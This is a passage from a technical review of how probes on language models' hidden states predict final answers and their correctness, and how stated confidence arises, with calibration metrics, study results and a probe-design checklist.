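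The MMLU result for Qwen3-8B suggests the opposite, since that probe followed the model's wrong answers. But a question that misleads the model in the same way every time would also produce this result. Testing the probe on runs of the same question that end in different answers would show whether it can tell those runs apart.

### How far ahead the answer is readable

Xu and colleagues tracked the final answer through the models' reasoning on 12 tasks. Their method, Tele-Lens, trains a small adapter to change a hidden state so that the model's own unembedding gives the final answer. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on these tasks.

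On Parity, the probe could read the answer only after the model had counted the last digit. In the trained model, the probe was at chance (0.51) with one digit left to count and reached 0.97 once the model had counted it. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the models could have worked out the answer one digit early, but the probe showed no sign that they did.

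On commonsense questions and MMLU, the Tele-Lens probe could partly predict the model's answer from the first tokens of its reasoning. Xu and colleagues regard this early answer as a rough impression, because on almost all tasks the early readout was less accurate than the model's direct answers without reasoning. That comparison is weak evidence for their view, because Tele-Lens reads one hidden state at a time and may miss information stored at other tokens.

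Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to look for the moment when a model settles. After each sentence i, they recorded the probability pᵢ of the forced answer's most likely first token. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that raises this probability most:

i* = the sentence i with the largest value of pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Every series has a largest step, so the evidence for a sharp boundary is how much larger that step is than the others. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest step was typically 4.6 times the second-largest, partly because Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which the model was wrong without reasoning and the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

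Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in the reasoning on competition maths problems and forced the answer again. With 20% of the numbers changed, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary, and in 61% when they came before it. With 50% changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. They conclude that the later reasoning has little or no effect on the answer, which seems too strong, since changing half the numbers in it altered the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison was also uneven, because when they changed numbers before the boundary, they removed all the later text, which the model might have used to recover.

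The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Xu and colleagues found it much later on tasks such as Parity, one or two steps before the end. The two findings are compatible if models keep checking their work after reaching an answer, because a long recheck places the boundary early in the text even when the model needed every step before it to find the answer.

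### Whether difficulty explains the differences

Early answers tend to appear on easy questions, both in the study by Boppana and colleagues and in the contrast between MMLU and the logic tasks in the other studies. But this pattern does not hold if difficulty means a low success rate. Qwen3.5-4B solved nearly all the DecisionDepth puzzles, yet a probe applied before the model started to reason found the final answer no more often than guessing would.

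Whether a model forms its answer before reasoning seems to depend on whether it can answer without writing out the steps. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the puzzles, and the models that Xu and colleagues tested were near chance on Parity. Kudo and colleagues gave the same explanation for the difference between sport questions and deduction. It would also explain why larger models form their answers earlier on the same questions, since they can do more of the computation in a single pass.

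Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty. However, their selection of runs excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, where early answers are most likely, and this limits the conclusion. The boundary's position also depends on how much a model writes after reaching its answer, which may differ between model families.

Difficulty therefore explains part of the disagreement. It cannot fully explain the reversal that Han and colleagues found, because they also changed the probe and the positions. It also doesn't explain why Kirin's probe followed the correct answer while the probe for Qwen3-8B followed the model's own answer. A better test would apply one probe to one model at comparable positions, vary only the number of steps a task requires, and report how accurately the model answers each task without reasoning.

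### A checklist for answer probes

1. Fix the layers, positions and success thresholds before training, and keep all runs of a question in the same set.
2. Check whether the text has already stated the answer at the chosen position.
3. Train a second probe to predict the next candidate mentioned, and compare each probe with its own baseline.
4. Measure how well the question's features and the visible text predict the same label.
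5. Report the model's wrong answers separately, and compare runs of the same question that end differently.
6. Shuffle the labels within each position, and investigate any score above chance.
7. If the probe finds nothing, confirm that its training worked and that it can detect a planted signal.
8. Test whether changing the hidden state changes the answer, after confirming that the intervention works where it should.

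## Predicting whether the fast answer is right

A probe can predict a model's answer almost perfectly without indicating whether that answer is correct. Suppose a model nearly always recommends walking to the car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A probe that predicts "walk" with 95% confidence is correctly predicting a wrong answer.

To predict correctness, researchers train the same kinds of probe on the same hidden states, but label each run 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This requires the correct answers to the training questions. The probe's output then estimates the chance that the model is right, and researchers can compare it with the confidence the model states when asked.

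### Measuring confidence

A confidence estimate should rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Its numbers should also match how often the model is right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this match. It sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

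Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) is the share that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both measures. In an invented set of twenty answers, ten have a confidence of 0.9 and seven of those are right, while the other ten have a confidence of 0.6 and six of those are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in the first group and equals it in the second, so the ECE is ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the first group contributes 7 · 0.1² + 3 · 0.9² = 2.50 and the second contributes 6 · 0.4² + 4 · 0.6² = 2.40, so the score is (2.50 + 2.40) / 20 = 0.245.

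Other ways of assigning confidence to the same twenty answers, 13 of them right, show how the measures differ:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten answers, 0.6 for ten | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| The same, with 0.9 lowered to 0.7 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for the right answers, 0.91 for the wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.290 | 1.00 |

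The last row shows that scores can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. A cut-off at 0.95 would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who read 0.91 as a 91% chance of being right would trust answers that are always wrong. Giving every answer a score of 0.65 produces a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin.

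### Probes that read only the question

If a model's hidden states show, before it writes anything, that it will fail, the user can skip the attempt. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such a signal in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question. Like Cox and colleagues, they computed a direction as a difference of means, in this case between the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly and those for questions it got wrong. They learned this direction from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it to other questions without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the question's text alone, represented as a vector from a separate embedding model. They also asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. The table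 gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
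| GSM8K, school maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so much of the probe's success there may have come from how hard the questions look from their wording alone. The probe transferred better, however, ranking best in 22 of 24 comparisons on the four new sets other than GSM8K. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where stated confidence reached 0.913 against the probe's 0.835, and Qwen 2.5 7B on medals, where the text-only classifier was slightly ahead.

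None of the methods worked well on GSM8K, and more TriviaQA training data did not help the probe. The models solved only 11–44% of these problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out the steps. A direction trained on GSM8K correctly classified 65–67% of the answers, compared with about 50% for the TriviaQA direction. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the models solve these problems, but in a different direction from the one for factual questions.

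Probes predict correctness on maths questions better when they are trained on maths. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained logistic probes to predict whether the most common of five sampled answers would be right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probes' AUROC was 0.845 on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and 0.784 on GSM8K. A classifier that used only the words in the question reached 0.761 on MATH and 0.568 on GSM8K.

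They also tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The separate results show a less uniform decline:

| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
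| AMC competitions | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

About four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where the model got only two of 30 problems wrong at high effort. The AMC results are better evidence of a decline because they cover nearly 3,000 questions. One plausible reason is that success depends more on what happens during long reasoning, which a hidden state at the end of the prompt cannot reflect. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest instead that the signal remains but is no longer linear, since a small neural network averaged 0.76 at high effort. But the network's gain over the linear probe also comes from the two AIME failures, and it did worse than the probe on GSM8K.

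The probes can help choose which model should answer a question. For each model i, Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated its chance of success p̂ᵢ and its cost ĉᵢ, then picked the model with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ − λ · ĉᵢ

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less. Simply using medium effort for every question would have saved about as much, however. It cost $11.78 and was right on 91.4% of the questions, compared with $12.56 and 92.1% for the probe-based choice.

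### What a correctness probe detects

Long programming tasks tend to be harder, so a probe could predict failure from the prompt's length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) checked this with Qwen3-4B on 444 tasks from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's first program would pass the tests. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training part of each of 50 random splits, which avoids inflating the result.

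The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Di Cicco then fitted a straight line that predicted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the prompt's length, and subtracted the prediction:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ · length)

A probe trained on what remained still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result. But length is a weak baseline. In two small coding models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested on the same benchmark, a classifier using the words of the task reached 0.84–0.86, close to the probes' 0.90–0.91. The 444 tasks also range from easy to hard, and the probe may mainly have separated the easy ones from the hard ones. As with the looped model that Kirin studied, a high score doesn't show that the probe detects more than the question's difficulty.

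If a probe detects only how difficult a question is, a probe trained on another model's hidden states should predict just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave two models the same questions and trained a probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems, probes on the other model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the first model's own.

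This might happen because models tend to fail on the same questions. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the unchanged probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states now gave an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as it would if the network were retrieving facts that only this model had learned. On maths problems there was no advantage at any depth.

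So a correctness probe mostly detects how hard a question is for models of similar ability, plus a little about what this particular model knows. That is enough to decide which questions need more care. It also suggests that someone without access to a model's hidden states could probe a comparable open-weight model instead, if they have enough graded answers from the original model.

Probes on hidden states can also predict how hard people find a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used AMC problems with difficulty ratings derived from students' results. Their probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with these ratings, but only 0.40–0.64 with the models' own success rates. Noise may explain part of the gap, since the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem from five attempts. The probes still predicted which problems the model would fail better than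 the difficulty ratings did.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

EF-8B, the smaller Eternis forecasting model, is overconfident. Sarfati and colleagues found that its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but only 37% of its forecasts were right. Its confidence was nearly accurate below 50% but too high above that level. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time.

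They trained probes to predict whether each forecast would be right, with a loss of −log p for a right forecast and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. This loss is lowest on average when p equals the true probability, so it encourages calibration, but their attention probes were still overconfident. The best results came from covariance pooling, which compresses each hidden state into two short vectors, multiplies their entries in pairs, and averages the products over all tokens. This lets the probe use information about which features occur together.

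This probe was applied at layer 21 of 36, late in the reasoning. On 3,020 test runs, its probabilities were closer to the actual success rates than stated confidence was, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. It was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758. Probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so reading the reasoning hardly improved the ranking.

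The comparison favours the probe in two ways. Sarfati and colleagues seem to have chosen its layer and design partly by how well these scored on the test questions. The probe had also learned from thousands of graded forecasts how often EF-8B is right, whereas the researchers used the stated confidence without correction. Since the probe and the stated confidence rank forecasts equally well, recalibrating the stated confidence with the same graded forecasts might close much of the gap.

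They repeated the forecasting test on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. They also ran a maths test on two versions of Qwen3-8B, one of which they had trained to state calibrated confidence. In the maths test, each comparison figure is the best result from any method that doesn't use a probe.

| Model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, rival | ECE, probe | ECE, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
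| EF-8B, forecasts | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B with calibration training, maths | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The probe's ranking advantage on GLM-4.7-Flash is uncertain because the model's reasoning often contained a draft of the answer. Among the 423 runs that had no draft and a usable stated confidence, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111. A similar check on GLM-4.5-Air left a clear lead of 0.110.

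The maths probes were trained on MATH problems and tested on 580 runs from the AIME and AMC competitions. They read the hidden state just before the final answer, so their results show how well a probe can assess finished reasoning, not a fast answer. On the model with calibration training, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe once it was recalibrated. The probes' advantage on forecasts may therefore have come partly from comparing them with stated confidence that had not been recalibrated. The probe was still better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, which is what matters for choosing which ones to check.

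### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model reasons, there is no particular answer to assess. A confidence estimate at that point can only describe how often the model would solve the question. After reasoning, it can describe whether the answer just given is right:

before: P(right | question)

after: P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model to write both estimates in every reply. During training, each model attempted every maths problem 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target for the estimate before reasoning is 24/32 = 0.75 in all 32 replies. The target for the estimate after reasoning is 1 in the 24 successful replies and 0 in the other eight. The reward for one reply is

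R = c + f + [1 − (p_before − s)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²]

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, f is 1 if the reply has the required format, and s is the share of successful attempts. The separate reward for being right matters because a model could otherwise earn a high calibration reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

When Finlay and colleagues trained everything at once, the estimates made before reasoning soon collapsed to a handful of values, because their reward varied less between replies than the other rewards did and so had little influence on training. They therefore trained these estimates alone first, for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one.

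The estimates can differ. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model was asked how many people each person with flu infected per round, if one person had led to 196 infections after two rounds. It began with a confidence of 0.80. Its equation had no whole-number solution, so it guessed 14 (the correct answer is 13) and lowered its confidence to 0.30.

On new problems of the kind used in training, the smaller model's ECE with CALIBER was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used only one estimate. The larger model's ECE was 0.022. A rival method, in which the model states its confidence before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 on these problems. But its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER, because the model's confidence was nearly the same for every question.

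CALIBER's scores all use the estimate after reasoning. The averages for the estimate before reasoning are less encouraging, especially on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that both models answered correctly only about 5% of the time:

| Replies | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, right | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| Maths, wrong | 0.626 | 0.545 | 0.912 | 0.646 |
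| SimpleQA, right | 0.429 | 0.468 | 0.878 | 0.534 |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 0.372 | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.443 |

Before reasoning, the larger model estimated about an 88% chance of answering correctly on questions it almost always got wrong. Even in maths, its early estimates barely differed between problems it solved and problems it failed. The smaller model's early estimates were more informative in maths, perhaps because it was trained for more steps on early estimates alone.

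Finlay and colleagues also swapped the targets, training the early estimate on single answers and the late one on the success rate. The late estimate's ECE was then higher for both models on the three question sets unlike the training data. On GPQA, for example, it was 0.143 instead of 0.025 for the larger model. On familiar problems, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped. The training schedules also seem to have differed for the larger model, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

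### Choosing a position, data and recalibration

Where to probe the model depends on what you are deciding. To decide whether to attempt a question, you have to probe at the end of the prompt. Chat models add a few formatting tokens there, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the best one to use varied with the model and the dataset, so all of them are worth trying on validation questions. If you are deciding whether to accept an answer, you can wait until the model has written it. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared both positions in five open-weight models and found that probes were better calibrated after the answer in most layers.

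Kale also found a way to pass some of this advantage to the earlier position. First, a probe on the hidden state after the answer learns to estimate the probability t that the answer is right. A second probe then learns to predict t from the hidden state before the answer, by minimising

Σᵢ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)²

where ĉᵢ is its own estimate. In use, only the second probe is needed, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer. Kale reports that it recovered much of the improvement in calibration. The gain may come from the targets, since a probability such as 0.7 carries more information about a question than a single success or failure. The early probe still has no access to mistakes that the model makes later.

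The exact layer usually matters little within the right region. Probes in Kale's study were best calibrated around layers 16–24, and the best layers for the forecasting probes on EF-8B were 19–24. In Di Cicco's code study, average cross-validation scores varied only from 0.873 to 0.878 across the last eight layers. But the best layer on TriviaQA ranged from 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, so each new model needs its own search.

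A simple probe needs little labelled data. The TriviaQA direction worked well with 160 graded questions, and did as well with 2,560 as with more than 48,000. With about 1,000 training examples per subject, Kale found that linear probes did better than more complex ones. Pooling probes have more to learn, and Sarfati and colleagues used 11,835 graded runs for each GLM model.

Recalibration turns a score into a usable probability. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, on graded questions that the probe has not trained on:

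p = σ(a · score + b)

Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. Platt scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged when a is positive, and isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties, so neither can fix a score that ranks answers poorly. The graded questions should resemble those the model will face. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the set. If the model is right 95% of the time in use, a probe trained on such a mixture will tend to give probabilities of being right that are too low.

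On new kinds of question, the probabilities and cut-offs usually fail before the ranking does. When Cencerrado and colleagues applied the TriviaQA direction for Ministral 8B to questions about cities, the AUROC was 0.840. But with the cut-off they had set on TriviaQA, the classifier's accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 77.4% for one trained on the city questions. The forecasting probe for EF-8B also became less reliable on Al Jazeera questions, where its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140, although stated confidence was worse at 0.178. In such cases, a few graded examples from the new source may be enough to set a new cut-off. (Confidence thresholds for ending the reasoning early raise further problems.)

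If the ranking fails too, the probe needs new training data. Even within maths, a probe can transfer better in one direction than the other. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a probe trained on MATH reached 0.725 on GSM8K, but one trained on GSM8K reached only 0.540 on MATH. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that correctness probes generally fail on new tasks, but do better when the probes for the two tasks rely on some of the same numbers in the hidden state. Training on a larger mixture of tasks did not solve the problem.

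## Where a model's stated confidence comes from

Most people who use a language model cannot train a probe on its hidden states, but they can ask it to state its confidence. The model might assess its answer only when asked, by comparing it with the question, which Kumaran and colleagues call just-in-time computation. Or it might retrieve an assessment it made while answering, which they call cached retrieval. A cached assessment could also affect what the model does when nobody asks about its confidence, such as whether it responds "I don't know".

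### Why the request cannot influence the stored state

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, and it got 77.4% right. They then gave it a new prompt containing, in order, the question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The model gave its rating immediately after that colon, without written reasoning.

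The request comes after the line break, so it cannot have affected the hidden states there. However, the prompt opens by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. This opening doesn't mention confidence, but it might suggest that an evaluation is coming, and ordinary conversations contain nothing like it.

### Four ways of changing the stored state

To build a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings and subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the rating, depending on the vector's sign, which should not happen if the model works out its confidence only at the final colon. Steering also worked at the last token of the answer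 but not at the first, as expected if the model assesses its confidence once the answer is nearly complete.

The researchers used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to restore a rating. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which pushed confident ratings down to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at the line break alone, and this brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring it should not help if the model rates its answer from scratch at the colon.

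The ablation experiment replaced the hidden state at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This removes whatever is specific to the current answer, and should disrupt the confidence rating only if the model uses that position. Ablating the line break partly disrupted the rating.

These results could still mean that the line break holds a summary of the answer rather than an assessment of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its hidden state with one from a different question. A stored assessment should move the confidence rating towards the other answer's rating, whereas a summary should disturb it in the same way whatever the other answer's rating was. The ratings moved towards those of the other answers, and by more than in swaps between answers with similar ratings.

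The table shows where each edit affected the rating in Gemma's 62 layers. The token after the line break served as a control.

| Edit | Line break | Next token | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | No effect | Strongest at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Partial recovery, layer 25 | No effect | Almost full recovery, after layer 30 |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, layer 25 | No effect | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |
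| Swapping | Strongest at layer 26 | No effect | Strongest in later layers |

The effects at the colon are expected, because the model produces its rating from the hidden state there. The earlier effects at the line break are better evidence for a stored assessment, but they were only partial. Full recovery was unlikely in the patching experiment because the damaged answer still affected every other position, but the model may also have other ways of arriving at a rating.

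### The route from answer to rating

To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions and counted how many ratings changed. They used the long prompt with ten classes and a much shorter one that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the colon to the control token changed about 10% of ratings, so only larger effects count as evidence.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
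|---|---|---|
| Short | From the question and answer to the colon | About 10% |
| Short | From the line break to the colon | About 21%, at layers 30–36 |
| Short | From the answer to the line break | About 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| Long | From the line break to the colon | No more than in the control |
| Long | From the line break to all later tokens | 20% |
| Long | From the answer's last token to all later tokens | 50% |
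| Long | The same, but the line break keeps its access | 20% |

With the short prompt, information appears to pass from the answer to the line break around layers 22–28, and from there to the colon around layers 30–36. With the long prompt, blocking the direct connection had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the assessment can also reach the colon through the more than 100 instruction tokens in between.

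Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model does not compute its confidence on request. Their results rule out this computation at the colon, which can lose direct access to the question and answer with little effect. But the instruction tokens also come after the line break, and some of them could assess the answer as the model processes the request. The last two rows suggest that the line break can carry much of the information, since the share of ratings that changed fell from 50% to 20% when the line break kept its access to the answer. However, cutting off the line break itself changed only 20% of ratings. A stored assessment is therefore clearly one source of the rating, but the evidence for their view that it is the main source is weaker.

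### More than the answer's probability

A stored assessment might simply repeat how probable the model found the words of its answer. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. The researchers then measured how much the hidden state at the line break added:

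R²_added = R²(probabilities and hidden state) − R²(probabilities)

At layer 40, the hidden state added 38 percentage points. This figure depends on the probe's settings, since a probe with a different one explained about 75% of the variance in another of their analyses. Layer 40 also comes after the layers where the colon seems to get information from the line break, so the probe may detect information that the model doesn't use for its rating.

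Token probabilities explained little of the ratings, but they identified correct answers slightly better than the ratings did. The mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.75, and the stated confidence had 0.71. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measurement can change which of the two looks better, even for the same answers.

The rating also does not seem to come from the hidden state that produces the answer. Steering, patching and ablation had no effect at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses its first word. A probe at that token explained only about 20% of the variance in the ratings.

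This may hold only for answers the model has to write out. In multiple-choice questions, the prompt already contains the options, so the model can assess them before it picks one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to Gemma 3 27B just before it chose among four options. The probe explained 39% of the variance in the confidence the model later stated, while a probe at the end of the question, before the options, explained none.

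### Other models and visible reasoning

Kumaran and colleagues found the same general pattern in Gemma 3 27B when they asked for a number from 0 to 100 and when they used maths problems. They also found it in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering was weaker there. On MMLU, swapping in a hidden state from a high-confidence answer tended to raise a low rating, though not by a statistically significant amount, and the opposite swap had less effect. They suggest this difference may be because Gemma rated most of its MMLU answers highly.

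The reasoning model Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, wrote up to 1,024 tokens before its final answer. Patching and swapping the line break after the answer again affected its confidence, but ablating the line break did not. Probes could predict the model's eventual rating increasingly well as the reasoning went on, and they did about as well at the last token of the reasoning as at the line break. Ablating the line break probably had no effect because the model had the same information in other places. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so this test included few low ratings.

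Most of these experiments used short factual answers, and in all of them the model gave its rating without reasoning about it. A model that checks its answer in writing before rating it could reach a different assessment. Kumaran and colleagues also did not test whether slightly rewording the request, or telling the model to sound cautious, changes the stored assessment or only the final rating.

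### Whether confidence affects what a model does

The companion study by Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models act on their confidence. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded each model's stated confidence and its option confidence c, the probability it gave its chosen option after a correction for overconfidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

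Option confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. For GPT-4o, the fitted curve was

P(abstain) = σ(2.746 − 4.871 · c)

where σ is the logistic function used for probes. The chance of abstaining is 69% at a confidence of 0.4 and 24% at 0.8, and it reaches 50% at about 0.56. The study gives 0.77 for that last point, based on a model with further predictors, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The thresholds also differed widely between models, and Gemma's was only about 0.38.

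To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma with the difference between its high-confidence and low-confidence states. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how much confidence the model required before answering.

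This division is less informative than it looks. The researchers defined the change in confidence as the best answer's gain in probability minus the abstain option's gain. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so this measure nearly restates whether it abstained. They also built the steering vector from prompts that allowed abstaining, so it may partly represent a preference for abstaining. The experiment shows that a direction related to confidence can control abstention, but not how much of the effect comes from the model's assessment of its answer.

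In the final part of the study, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow it exactly. When GPT-4o's option confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80% until the researchers reworded the instruction. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" can therefore make a model more cautious without making it apply the 90% threshold exactly.

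The confidence the models stated in words also helped predict when they would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for option confidence. Yet it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53–0.60, compared with 0.63–0.75 for option confidence.

### What a user can infer

A stated confidence is better evidence that a model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models, four of them reasoning models, answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or to abstain. Kumaran compared how well the same ratings predicted the two outcomes:

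gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness

The gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for confidence based on token probabilities.

A gap could arise even if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever that estimate falls below some level, the estimate will predict abstention very well even if it is inaccurate. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model later abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

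In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, also predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of whether it is right. But the ratings could still be poor estimates of correctness. A model that wrongly estimates that its answer is correct will also rate it highly and keep that answer later, and token probabilities may not capture every such mistake. Either way, when a model repeats its answer with high confidence, the user has no independent evidence for it.

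A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who gave it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the confidence models assigned to the same answer when it appeared as their own and when it came from the user. The models were consistently more confident when the answer appeared as their own. They rated some wrong answers near zero when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Presenting an answer as someone else's proposal may therefore produce a more critical rating.

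Numerical confidence ratings are less reliable than confidence expressed in words, at least in one small model. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, some of which did not contain enough information for a definite answer. In one, a pencil is in one of three boxes, the text rules out only one box, and the model is asked whether the pencil is in a particular one of the other two. On such puzzles, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in a sentence with words such as "is" or "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

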